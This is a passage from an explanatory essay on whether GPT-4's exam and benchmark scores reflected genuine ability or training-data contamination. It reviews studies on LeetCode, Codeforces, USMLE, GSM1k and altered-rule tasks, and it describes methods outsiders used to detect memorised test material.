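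One of those assumptions is that a person who does well on a test will also do well on a similar one. Researchers at Microsoft had given GPT-4 a stacking puzzle with a laptop, a bottle, a book, a nail and nine eggs, and were impressed by its sensible plan. Mitchell gave it a similar puzzle with a toothpick, a bowl of pudding, a glass of water and a marshmallow. GPT-4 suggested balancing the full glass on the marshmallow, which a person who understood why the first stack was stable would not have done.

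### What the exams could still show

The best reply is that these objections do not apply equally to every test. Taylor Webb, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, created new problems to test whether GPT-3 could solve unfamiliar ones. He adapted a type of IQ puzzle in which people look for the pattern in a grid of shapes, replacing the shapes with numbers. He had never heard of anything like these puzzles, so GPT-3 could hardly have memorised the answers, yet it scored better than a group of undergraduates on some of his tests. Its success suggests a more general ability to find patterns.

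Mitchell told Heaven that the study was well done but thought Webb had made the puzzles easier by removing the visual part. GPT-4 did worse than people on her own pattern puzzles. GPT-3 also failed to work out how to move gumballs from one bowl to another with objects such as a cardboard tube, which Webb said children could easily do. Webb's result is therefore evidence of a real but uneven ability, and it does not show that a good test score indicates common sense, as it usually would.

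The bar exam's practical tasks offer a partial answer to Narayanan and Kapoor. Candidates receive a file of documents and a small library of legal sources, and must use them to write a memo or other legal document. The cases take place in invented states whose law may differ from real law, so a candidate who relies on memory can easily go wrong. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to find this difficult and were surprised by how well it kept to the materials. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6, the same as on the essays.

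This score is better evidence of useful legal skill than the multiple-choice score, because the task is closer to real work and memorization helps less. However, it comes from only two tasks, which were marked as informally as the essays. The multiple-choice section has the most reliable score, but it is the part of the exam least like a lawyer's job.

The construct validity argument shows that a high exam score is weak evidence that GPT-4 could do professional work, but it does not show that GPT-4 was bad at such work. To find that out, researchers had to test GPT-4 on professional tasks.

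### Tests of professional work

In March 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor called for studies of professionals doing their real jobs with AI, instead of contests between a professional and a bot. Two such studies of GPT-4 appeared later that year.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave realistic business tasks to 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had access to GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants with GPT-4 finished about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated much more highly. The researchers also included one task that looked similar but that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. On this task, consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it.

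For *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz asked law students to complete realistic legal tasks, such as drafting a contract, with or without GPT-4, and marked the results without knowing which students had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and not on every task. Where quality improved, the weakest students gained the most. These results are roughly what one would expect from a model that wrote about as well as an average bar exam candidate, and they fit Martínez's estimates much better than a place in the top 10%.

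## How well did GPT-4 do on questions it could not have seen?

GPT-4 solved few new Codeforces problems, but their writers try hard to make them original. Researchers also tested GPT-4 on newly posted interview problems, paywalled medical questions, new school arithmetic problems and familiar tasks with altered rules. It did well on some of these, and its score depended heavily on how closely the new questions resembled old ones.

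### New problems on LeetCode

Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft had access to an early version of GPT-4 before its release. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), they reported that the model had passed mock job interviews on LeetCode, a practice site for programmers. Those questions could have been in its training data, so the team also collected 100 LeetCode problems posted after 8 October 2022, more than a year after the training cutoff.

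GPT-4 wrote a program for each problem, and LeetCode's system judged it. The team compared GPT-4's results with the success rates of people who had entered LeetCode's contests.

| Difficulty | GPT-4, first attempt | GPT-4, five attempts | LeetCode users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.2% | 86.4% | 72.2% |
| Medium | 40.0% | 60.0% | 37.7% |
| Hard | 10.7% | 14.3% | 7.0% |

GPT-4 solved 38 of the 100 problems on its first attempt and 53 within five. Its first-attempt score was about the same as the human users' score. Its apparent lead on hard problems means little, because it solved only 3 of the 28 (10.7%). The human users also had a time limit, so some of them probably ran out of time before they reached the hardest problem.

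The main objection is that a problem new to LeetCode may have appeared elsewhere earlier. LeetCode does not choose problems for their novelty. Many are questions that companies have asked in job interviews, and candidates may have discussed them online for years before the site added them. A problem posted in November 2022 could therefore closely resemble one in training data from 2019.

OpenAI ran its own LeetCode test with 166 problems. GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems (76%), 21 of 80 medium ones (26%) and 3 of 45 hard ones (7%). GPT-3.5 solved 12 easy problems, 8 medium ones and no hard ones. OpenAI's substring-match check for contamination flagged none of the problems. But the technical report does not give their dates, so the results are weaker evidence of how GPT-4 does on new problems than Microsoft's results are.

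The two sets of results are broadly similar. The largest difference is on medium problems, where GPT-4 scored 40% in Microsoft's test and 26% in OpenAI's. With 50 problems in one group and 80 in the other, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 10% of the time.

### Why new Codeforces problems were harder

GPT-4 solved about 70% of the easy LeetCode problems in these tests. In the study by Huang and colleagues, it solved only 11.73% of easy Codeforces problems published after its training cutoff. The results differ partly because "easy" means different things on the two sites.

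LeetCode prepares people for job interviews, so it drills standard methods. One typical problem is to find the longest stretch of a text in which no letter appears twice. The usual solution moves a front marker along the text until a letter repeats, then moves a back marker forward until the repeat is gone. The same method, with small changes, solves dozens of other LeetCode problems. A programmer who knows it, or a model trained on many solutions that use it, mainly has to recognise that it applies.

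Easy Codeforces problems usually require more insight than programming. The program for "Watermelon" is a single test of the weight, and the hard part is noticing that this is enough. Problems in a new contest require different observations. Most experienced contestants make them quickly, but GPT-4 usually didn't.

The two results are therefore compatible. GPT-4 could often adapt a familiar method to a new problem, but it was poor at finding an idea it had not learned in training. The earlier formula used *u* for a model's accuracy on questions it has not seen, but GPT-4 had no single value of *u*, even within programming. It was around 0.7 for easy LeetCode problems and 0.12 for easy Codeforces problems, if the LeetCode problems really were unseen.

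LeetCode was probably a better guide than Codeforces for someone deciding whether to use GPT-4 at work, because a lot of everyday programming consists of adapting known methods and very little resembles a Codeforces round. But neither site tests whether a model can safely change a large existing program.

### Medical questions behind a paywall

Doctors in the United States must pass a three-step licensing exam, the USMLE. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on two official sets of practice questions bought from the organisation that runs the exam. Four of the five researchers worked at Microsoft and the fifth at OpenAI.

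| Practice set | Questions | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, five examples | GPT-3.5, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self Assessment | 2,173 | 83.76% | 86.65% | 53.61% |
| Sample Exam | 376 | 84.31% | 86.70% | 58.78% |

A candidate needs roughly 60% to pass. The paper's introduction describes the scores of about 86.7% as achieved without examples, but its results tables show that the prompts for those scores included five sample questions and answers. GPT-4's scores with and without examples differ little, and it passed comfortably either way.

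Nori and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt that memorisation explained these scores. One was that the questions were behind a paywall, which makes them less likely to appear in text gathered from the web. A paywall is a weaker guarantee than publication after the training cutoff, though, because students who buy practice tests may post the questions on forums or copy them into shared revision notes.

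Their second reason was a test for memorised text, which they called MELD. It prompts the model to reproduce a question and measures how close the output is to the original using the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. "Liver" and "river", for example, are one change apart.

In the first test with MELD, GPT-4 reproduced questions from SQuAD 2.0, a public reading benchmark that had been online for years, with 99% overlap 17% of the time. It never reached even 50% overlap on questions from the medical exams.

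The contrast is informative, but Nori and colleagues cautioned that MELD has high precision and unknown recall. A match is good evidence that a question was in the training data, but questions without a match may have been in it too. Even for SQuAD, the test found no match 83% of the time.

The lack of matches is stronger evidence across a whole exam than for a single question. If GPT-4 had memorised 20 of the medical questions as thoroughly as it had SQuAD's, the chance of MELD missing all 20 would have been 0.83^20, or about 2%. GPT-4 therefore probably had not memorised a large part of either exam word for word. But MELD would not detect questions that appeared in the training data only once, or in a reworded form, if GPT-4 had learned the answers without being able to reproduce the text.

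The third reason, OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 did no better on flagged exam questions, is only as reliable as the substring match behind it.

Nori and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that could not process images, although about one question in seven referred to a photograph, graph or chart. On the Self Assessment, with five examples, it scored 89.51% on the text-only questions and 69.75% on those with a missing picture. A model that had memorised the answers would not have needed the pictures, so the drop of 20 points suggests that GPT-4 was mostly working from the text of the questions. This is only mild evidence, because the picture questions may also have been harder.

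A correct answer to a question with a missing picture is not in itself evidence of contamination, because the text may be enough to answer it. One question described a man who had had heartburn after late or spicy meals for ten years, and referred to a photograph of his oesophagus. GPT-4 chose the right cause, a muscle that relaxes too often, and explained that the man's history pointed to it regardless of the photograph.

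The combined evidence makes it likely that GPT-4 could answer most new medical exam questions of this type. It relied partly on remembering medical facts, such as that a parasite common in sub-Saharan Africa can cause blood in the urine, but the exam demands the same of doctors. Its score would be misleading if it had instead memorized that the answer to question 14 is D. However, the practice sets contain only multiple-choice questions. The real exam's third step also includes 13 simulated cases in which candidates manage a patient over time, and Nori and colleagues did not score GPT-4 on those.

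### A new copy of GSM-8K

The most direct way to find out whether a model has memorised a benchmark is to write a new version of it. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI developers, did this for GSM-8K, a set of school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They called their version GSM1k.

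Scale AI paid people to write the new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM-8K problems and had to produce an original one that needed a similar number of steps. In one new problem, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, and the solver must find the selling price per share ($44). A second person then solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team kept 1,205 of them, chosen so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM-8K.

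A comparison of old and new problems is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. People shown four GSM-8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM-8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. GPT-2, which OpenAI released before GSM-8K existed, scored about the same on both sets, but this comparison has little value because it got less than 1% right on each.

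| Model | Developer | GSM-8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 91.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 89.8% | 89.5% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Meta | 75.2% | 69.0% |
| Phi-2 | Microsoft | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 01.AI | 43.7% | 35.7% |

The first version of the study, from May 2024, reported drops of up to 13 percentage points. In the revised version, the largest drop is 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat. Most of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, whatever their size.

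GPT-4 scored 1.2 points higher on the new problems than on the old ones. That difference could be due to chance, but each set had more than a thousand problems, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have had an advantage of more than about one point on the old ones. Zhang and colleagues ran their tests between April and July 2024, so they probably used a later version of GPT-4 than the one OpenAI first released.

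GPT-4's GSM1k result is some of the best evidence that a high GPT-4 score did not come from memorised test questions. But GPT-4 was trained on part of GSM-8K's training set, which would have helped it just as much with GSM1k because Scale AI's writers imitated the same style. GSM1k can therefore reveal memorised answers, but not an advantage from training on one type of problem.

Zhang and colleagues suggested two reasons why the strongest models showed almost no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have learned to solve such problems so well that having seen the old ones made little difference. They thought the second reason was more likely because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

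They also found that models with larger drops tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM-8K, as expected if those models had trained on it. The rank correlation was fairly weak, at 0.36. Some models had large drops but showed no sign of having memorised the text. Developers might have trained those models on similar problems, or used GSM-8K scores to choose which version to release.

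Even the models that lost most had not merely memorised answers. Phi-2 dropped by six points but still solved half of the new problems.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

GSM1k changed the questions but kept the rules of arithmetic. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) altered one assumption in each of 11 tasks that language models handled well, so that the same kind of reasoning led to a different answer. The study used the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

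The simplest task was adding two-digit numbers in another number base. In ordinary base 10, a column carries over when it reaches ten. In base 9, it carries over at nine, and there is no digit 9. To add 35 and 46 in base 9, start with 5 + 6, which is eleven, or one nine and two left over. Write 2 and carry 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 is 8, so the answer is 82, instead of the 81 it would be in base 10. Anyone who understands carrying can do this with some care.

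Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 1,000 sums in each base. They prompted it with and without an instruction to think step by step, and also tried adding 16 worked examples to the step-by-step prompt.

| Base | Answer only | Step by step | Step by step, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
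| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |

GPT-4's arithmetic accuracy fell from 100% in base 10 to 23.4% in base 9. Misunderstood instructions cannot explain most of the drop, because GPT-4 usually knew where to carry in base 9. When Wu and colleagues tested this by asking which number comes next, it answered correctly 90% of the time.

GPT-4 was more accurate in bases that appear more often in text. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to base 10.

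Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to solve the HumanEval programming problems in ThonPy, a language they invented that is identical to Python except that the first item in a list is number 1 instead of number 0. GPT-4's score also fell, from 87.4% in Python to 68.2% in ThonPy.

Many HumanEval programs work whether list positions are numbered from zero, as in Python, or from one, as in ThonPy, so the fairest comparison uses the 53 problems whose published solutions fail in ThonPy. On those, GPT-4 scored 82.5% in Python and 40.5% in ThonPy. Copying the published solutions would have scored zero in ThonPy, so GPT-4 must have adapted its programs in many cases or found solutions that did not depend on the numbering.

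GPT-4 had to judge whether a four-move chess opening was legal. With step-by-step prompting, it was right 87.8% of the time under the normal rules. When the knights and bishops swapped starting positions, it was right 53.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, although it could state the new positions perfectly. In a logic task with premises rewritten to contradict common sense, its accuracy fell less, from 98.8% to 82.7%.

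### What partial success on altered tasks shows

GPT-4's 23.4% in base 9 shows that it could apply the unfamiliar rule, though unreliably. If it had only been reciting stored answers, it would have failed almost completely. Anthropic's Claude, also in the study, scored 99.8% in base 10 but only 0.2% in base 9. Claude's base-9 score also shows that ordinary base-10 addition earned almost no credit on these sums.

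If GPT-4 had learned a fully general method of addition, the number base should hardly have mattered. Its large drops in accuracy suggest that much of its skill was tied to the usual version of each task. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum and can occur together. They also found that GPT-4 did best on the altered versions of tasks whose usual versions it handled well, which suggests that the two versions drew partly on the same skill.

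A test score can mislead even without contamination. If a base-10 addition test used only sums that were absent from the training data, GPT-4 would still get nearly all of them right. The score would accurately measure its base-10 addition, but it would mislead anyone who took it as evidence that GPT-4 could follow any clearly stated rule for adding numbers.

The exact size of the falls may be misleading, partly because an altered task may be harder. Sums in base 9 tend to have more digits, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. Most people would also be slower and less accurate in base 9, at least at first. Wu and colleagues expected that people would manage if they had enough time, but did not test anyone. The falls could also look too small, because some of the altered tasks probably appeared in GPT-4's training data.

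The best evidence that GPT-4 had some ability to do these tasks is its improvement when given worked examples. With 16 examples in the prompt, its step-by-step accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, and the gap between base 8 and base 10 disappeared. GPT-4 had not been trained further, so it must already have had most of the ability it needed but often failed to use it without examples. However, the improvement was levelling off by the sixteenth example, and GPT-4 still got more than one sum in ten wrong in bases 9, 11 and 16.

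For users in 2023, GPT-4 was fairly dependable when a new question followed a common pattern, as in GSM1k, but much less so when a familiar-looking question contained an unusual condition. For example, it was less dependable for a lawyer asking about a rule that one state applies differently from all the others, though a few worked examples in the prompt might have helped.

### Later models in new contests

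GPT-4's failure on new Codeforces problems does not indicate how well current AI models perform. From late 2024, OpenAI and other developers released reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. These models soon did much better in tests on recent contests.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) introduced a benchmark of problems from Codeforces and major international contests, collected as they appeared, before solutions could spread. In June 2025, the best model, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 53% of the medium problems (those rated between 2000 and 3000 on Codeforces) on its first attempt and none of the hard ones. By the Elo formula, a contestant with GPT-4's rating of 392 would solve a problem rated 2000 about once in 10,000 attempts.

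LiveOIBench, released in October 2025, used 403 problems from 72 programming olympiads for school pupils, held between 2023 and 2025. GPT-5 did better than about 82% of human contestants. Some of those contests took place before GPT-5's training cutoff, so contamination could have helped it with some of the problems.

Live contests remove the doubt about contamination because their problems are new. At the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading contest for school pupils, an OpenAI system scored higher than all but five of the 330 human contestants. In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, the main contest for university teams. The best human team solved 11.

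The 2026 IOI took place in Tashkent in August. Nearly 400 contestants took part, and Xu Qiwen of China won with 498.27 points out of 600, according to Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4 on the same problems. A gold medal required 361.12.

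The Nvidia team ran its system during the contest, so the training data could not have contained the problems. The system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the human contestants. But the team had already trained its models on 22,000 selected programming problems, and that training accounted for much of the system's success. On the 2025 IOI problems, further training raised the smaller model's score from 130 to 291.

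The rest of that model's improvement came from a procedure that generates many different programs, evaluates them and uses the results to write better ones. This raised its score from 291 to 468, above the 2025 gold-medal line of 438.3. GPT-4 got ten attempts at each problem in OpenAI's Codeforces test but had no such procedure, so the comparison is between a chatbot's underlying model and a specialised contest system. Even so, Ginsburg believes the 2026 result was the first time an AI system had beaten the top human score on a set of IOI problems.

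## How can a test score be checked when the training data is secret?

Testing a model on new questions measures how well it handles unseen material, but doesn't show whether its published scores on older tests were inflated. To judge those scores, outsiders had to find out whether a test had been in the training data. In 2023 several research groups developed ways to infer this from a model's behaviour, mostly by asking for something the model would be very unlikely to produce unless it had been trained on the test.

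### Completing a half-finished question

A model that has memorised a test question should be able to finish it from the first part. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Pick ten items at random from one part of a benchmark, such as its test set.
2. Cut each item short, tell the model which benchmark and which part it comes from, and ask for the exact ending.
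3. Compare the model's endings with the originals.
4. Treat the whole part as contaminated if at least one ending matches exactly or at least two match almost exactly.

The method needs only the model's written replies, so anyone who could send GPT-4 a message could use it. Golchin and Surdeanu tried it on the June 2023 version with seven public benchmarks. They found signs that GPT-4 had been trained on test or validation items from three of them: AG News (sorting news stories by topic), XSum (one-sentence summaries of news articles) and WNLI (working out what a pronoun refers to). For two others, they found signs only of items from the benchmark's training set.

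The researchers also checked the method on models known to be contaminated. After they trained GPT-3.5 further on parts of three benchmarks, it reproduced at least one item from each exactly. GPT-4 produced near-copies of problems from the GSM-8K training set, and OpenAI had said that GPT-4's training data included part of that set.

Golchin and Surdeanu report that the method was right about GPT-4 in all 14 cases. They compared its verdicts with those of two experts who read the same endings and applied the same rule. The result shows that an automatic judge can recognise a match as well as a person can. It doesn't show how often the method misses contamination, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether GPT-4 had been trained on the data in each case.

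A long exact match is hard to explain without memorisation, but a short one may be a good guess. In one WNLI item, a dog chases a cat up a tree, and the text ends "It waited at the top." GPT-4 received this text, the benchmark's name and a label showing that the missing sentence follows from the text. It reproduced the missing sentence exactly, writing "The cat waited at the top." Without the benchmark's name, it wrote a different, longer sentence. However, WNLI items typically repeat part of the text with a noun in place of the pronoun, so a model that knew the format could have written this sentence without seeing the item.

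The stories in the AG News dataset also appeared on news sites, so GPT-4 could have learned a story's text there without seeing the topic label that serves as the answer.

A model's failure to complete any benchmark items is only weak evidence that they were absent from its training data. If GPT-4 could recite 5% of a benchmark's questions, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Post-training might also discourage a model from reciting text it remembers. Golchin and Surdeanu tried an older method that asks a model for the first items of a benchmark. In all 14 cases, GPT-4 gave details such as the data format instead of the items, which they thought was probably due to filters against reproducing copyrighted text.

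The study is good evidence that some published test material got into the training data. But OpenAI had not used any of the seven benchmarks to advertise GPT-4, so the study is not direct evidence about MMLU or the bar exam.

### Restoring a deleted option

In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested MMLU by deleting a wrong answer from each multiple-choice question and asking the model to fill the gap. They chose a wrong answer because a model can work out the right one without having seen the question, but many wrong answers are possible. GPT-4 restored the exact wording of the missing option 57% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 52% of the time. OpenAI had estimated that about 0.6% of MMLU questions were in GPT-4's pre-training data.

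This test also needs only text replies. However, 57% is not the share of questions GPT-4 had memorised, since some wrong answers are easy to guess. Suppose a question asks for the largest planet, and the visible options are Jupiter, Saturn and Neptune. Of the five remaining planets, Uranus is the natural guess for the hidden option because it is the only other giant.

Let *m* be the share of questions whose options the model has memorised, and *g* the share of the others for which it guesses the missing option. Then

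restoration rate = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *g*

If GPT-4 could never guess an option it had not memorised, a rate of 57% would mean that it had memorised 57% of the options. If it could guess 30% of those it had not memorised, the memorised share would be about 39%, and if it could guess half, 14%. To measure how often it can guess correctly, testers would have to give the same model newly written questions of the same kind.

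OpenAI's low estimate is a reason to think that guessing accounted for much of the 57%. A model that recalls the exact wording of an option has probably seen a close copy of the question, and the substring match always finds an exact copy. But the match could miss a page that kept the options and reworded the question.

GPT-4 scored 16 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on MMLU, but only five points higher than ChatGPT at restoring missing answer options. Memorised questions could have raised both models' scores, but because the restoration rates were similar, they probably do not explain most of GPT-4's lead on MMLU.

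Some later users of the test have paid too little attention to guessing. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applied it to six models with 513 MMLU questions and assumed that the chance of guessing an option exactly was about zero. It also used Deng and colleagues' second task, in which the model restores a word deleted from the question, and put the chance of guessing that word at about 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000. That figure assumes every word in the vocabulary is equally likely. But language models learn to do something close to this task in pre-training, when they predict words from context, so they will often succeed with a sentence they have never seen. The study flagged a question as contaminated if the model got this one word right, which must produce many false alarms.

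Comparing old questions with new ones is a better approach. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied the missing-option test to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three restored options much less often on newly generated questions about finance and machine learning than on three existing benchmarks. Their success rate on the new questions roughly shows how often they succeed by guessing. The comparison is imperfect because the wrong answers in the new questions may have been less predictable.

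A model that fails to fill in a missing answer option may still have seen the question in training. Many web pages give a question with only its correct answer, and a model trained on such a page could answer the question correctly without learning any of the wrong options.

### Naming a character in a novel

Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, designed a test for books in which guessing is much less of a problem. They took 100 short passages from each of 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020. Each passage contained one character's name and no other names. They blanked out the name and asked the model to supply it. In one passage from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, for example, someone goes to the farm with his family to plant yams, and the answer is Okonkwo.

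One of the researchers tried the test without looking anything up and got 0%. Answering "Mary" every time would have scored 0.6%, and GPT-4 did far better than either on some books.

| Book or group of books | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% | 82% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% | 43% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 62% | 13% |
| *1984* | 57% | 30% |
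| Science fiction and fantasy, average | 23.5% | 10.8% |
| Bestsellers, average | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| English-language fiction from outside the US and UK, average | 2.0% | 0.9% |

A high score is strong evidence that the model trained on text from the book, but not necessarily on a complete copy, because fans and students quote famous novels widely online. It also doesn't show that the model memorised every passage, since a model that recognises the style of *Alice* can answer "Alice" each time and usually be right.

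GPT-4 tended to score higher on books that were more popular online. Among books published before 1928, the rank correlation between its score and the number of Google results for short extracts was 0.74, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. A low score therefore doesn't show that a book was absent from the training data, since an obscure novel may have been included once and left no trace that this test can detect. The same problem probably applies to most exam questions, which are likely to appear online less often than text from a popular book like *Alice*.

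Chang and colleagues also found that the models were better at estimating when a book first appeared if they had memorised it. A researcher who tested them on famous novels would therefore overestimate how well they could date an unfamiliar one. Using old Codeforces problems to predict performance on new ones leads to the same error.

### Testing for the published order

All three tests leave some doubt about whether the model guessed. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) used the order of the questions to put a strict limit on that doubt.

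A benchmark usually comes as a file with its questions in an arbitrary order. A model that wasn't trained on the file should, on average, assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one, however well it answers the questions. If the file was in its training data, the model may have learned which question follows which, and so assign the published order a higher probability.

To measure this, the tester needs the model's log probabilities. A language model gives each token a probability based on the text before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole file, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that a computer can handle. The simplest version of the test compares the published order with *n* random shuffles:

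*p* = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (*n* + 1)

With 99 shuffles, a model that was not trained on the file would have a 1 in 100 chance of ranking the published order first, so a first-place ranking gives *p* = 0.01.

This version needs a huge number of shuffles to produce a very small *p*. Oren and colleagues therefore divided the file into about 50 blocks and shuffled the questions within each one. For each block, they compared the published order with the average of the shuffled orders, then used a standard statistical test to check whether the model assigned higher probability to the published order across the blocks. If the published order has even a small advantage in every block, the pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance.

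To see how much contamination the test could detect, the researchers trained a small model on 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, and planted ten sets of test questions in the data. The test detected all seven sets planted at least ten times, with *p*-values of around 10^−11 or smaller, but missed all three planted once. In further trials, it began to detect some sets at two copies and became fairly dependable at around four.

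A positive result shows that the model trained on the file, as long as the published order of the questions is arbitrary. In some files it isn't, because the questions are numbered or follow a logical order. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 files because the test gave positive results even for models that could not have seen them. A positive result does not show how much the score rose, because a model may have learned the order of a file without remembering many of its answers.

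The test can miss contamination because it detects only copies of the file that keep the questions in their original order, and usually only if the file is repeated in the training data. It would not detect a single bar exam question on a tutoring website. It would also miss a file that was shuffled before training, and might miss one in which every question was reworded.

Oren and colleagues ran the test on several models with public weights, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, but not on GPT-4. They found little evidence of contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral on a set of school science questions (*p* = 0.001), though they warned that this result was borderline after so many comparisons.

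Other methods also rely on probabilities. One, described in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), looks only at the least probable tokens in a question. If the model assigns even those a fairly high probability, the question may have been in its training data. But a question in plain, conventional English also contains few surprising words, so this method cannot offer the same guarantee as the order test.

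*Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) points out that researchers had validated many detection methods on older, easier benchmarks, while developers were advertising their models with harder tests of mathematics and programming. A method that works well on news stories may not work on short word problems full of numbers.

### Could outsiders run these tests on GPT-4?

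The three tests that need only text replies worked on GPT-4, and researchers used them all in 2023. The order test did not work, because it needs the probability of a text that the tester supplies. OpenAI's interface gave no probabilities when Chang and colleagues did their study, which is one reason they chose a fill-in test.

OpenAI later let developers see the probability of each token in the model's reply, along with up to five likely alternatives at each position (OpenAI, *Using logprobs*, December 2023). This does not give the probability of a benchmark file, because the file is part of the request, not the reply. A tester could have sent the file piece by piece and looked for the correct next token among the five alternatives. But that would have taken a separate request for nearly every token, and it would have given no probability whenever the correct token was not in the top five.

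Outsiders also could not test the base model, which produced the MMLU and HumanEval scores. The public interface offered only post-trained versions, which may be less likely to recite text.

These versions are no longer available on the ordinary interface. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that the company shut down gpt-4-0314, the original March 2023 version, on 26 March 2026. The company scheduled the shutdown of gpt-4-0613, the June 2023 version, and GPT-4 Turbo for 23 October 2026. Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* on 27 October that this shutdown had gone ahead. Some models with similar names, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, remain available until January 2027, but their results would not be evidence about the 2023 model.

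In June 2023, OpenAI said only that it would not retire the original version of GPT-4 before June 2024. It kept the model available for much longer, giving researchers three years to test it, which is long by the industry's standards. OpenAI also notes that some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model is shut down, but this is a commercial arrangement that doesn't give researchers a right of access.

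The shutdown limits what researchers can still learn about the 2023 dispute. They can reanalyse the raw results that Roberts and colleagues released. But they can no longer use the public interface to count how many Codeforces problems from each month of 2021 GPT-4 could solve, which would have helped to explain the sudden break that September. They also cannot measure how often it would guess a missing option in questions written after 2023, the figure most needed to interpret Deng and colleagues' result. If OpenAI has kept the model's weights, it could run both experiments itself or let someone else do so.

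### Evidence from the courts

Lawsuits gave a few outsiders a more direct route to the training data. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Its complaint included, in effect, a large completion test. In 100 examples, GPT-4 was given the beginning of an article and continued with long passages almost identical to the original. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and misleading prompts to get these results. Even if that is true, the model could not have produced the passages without seeing the text in training. The number of attempts is more relevant to how often ordinary users would see copied articles.

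In a separate case brought by the Authors Guild, court papers unsealed in 2024 showed that OpenAI had deleted two collections of books used to train GPT-3. OpenAI said it stopped using them in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022 because they were no longer in use. The authors' lawyers believed the collections had contained more than 100,000 published books. Once a company deletes part of a model's training data, it can no longer search all of that data for test questions when checking old scores. The court papers did not establish what had happened to GPT-4's data.

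OpenAI later agreed to let the authors' lawyers inspect training data on a secure computer without internet access, which showed that a company can let outsiders search its data without publishing it. But the lawyers were looking for their clients' books and articles and had no reason to look for MMLU or bar exam questions. Although the copyright evidence makes it more believable that GPT-4 had memorised widely copied text of any kind, it does not settle the argument over a particular test score.

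### A newer benchmark with the same problem

Contamination remained a problem after GPT-4. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes one of the most widely used tests of AI programming in the years that followed. The test has 500 tasks based on real bug reports from 12 public Python projects. A model receives the report and the project's code and must fix the bug, and automatic tests check the fix. The original fixes are also public, so they can easily end up in training data.

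OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026, calling it "increasingly contaminated". The company checked whether leading models, including its own and its competitors', could reproduce the original repairs, which was in effect a completion test.

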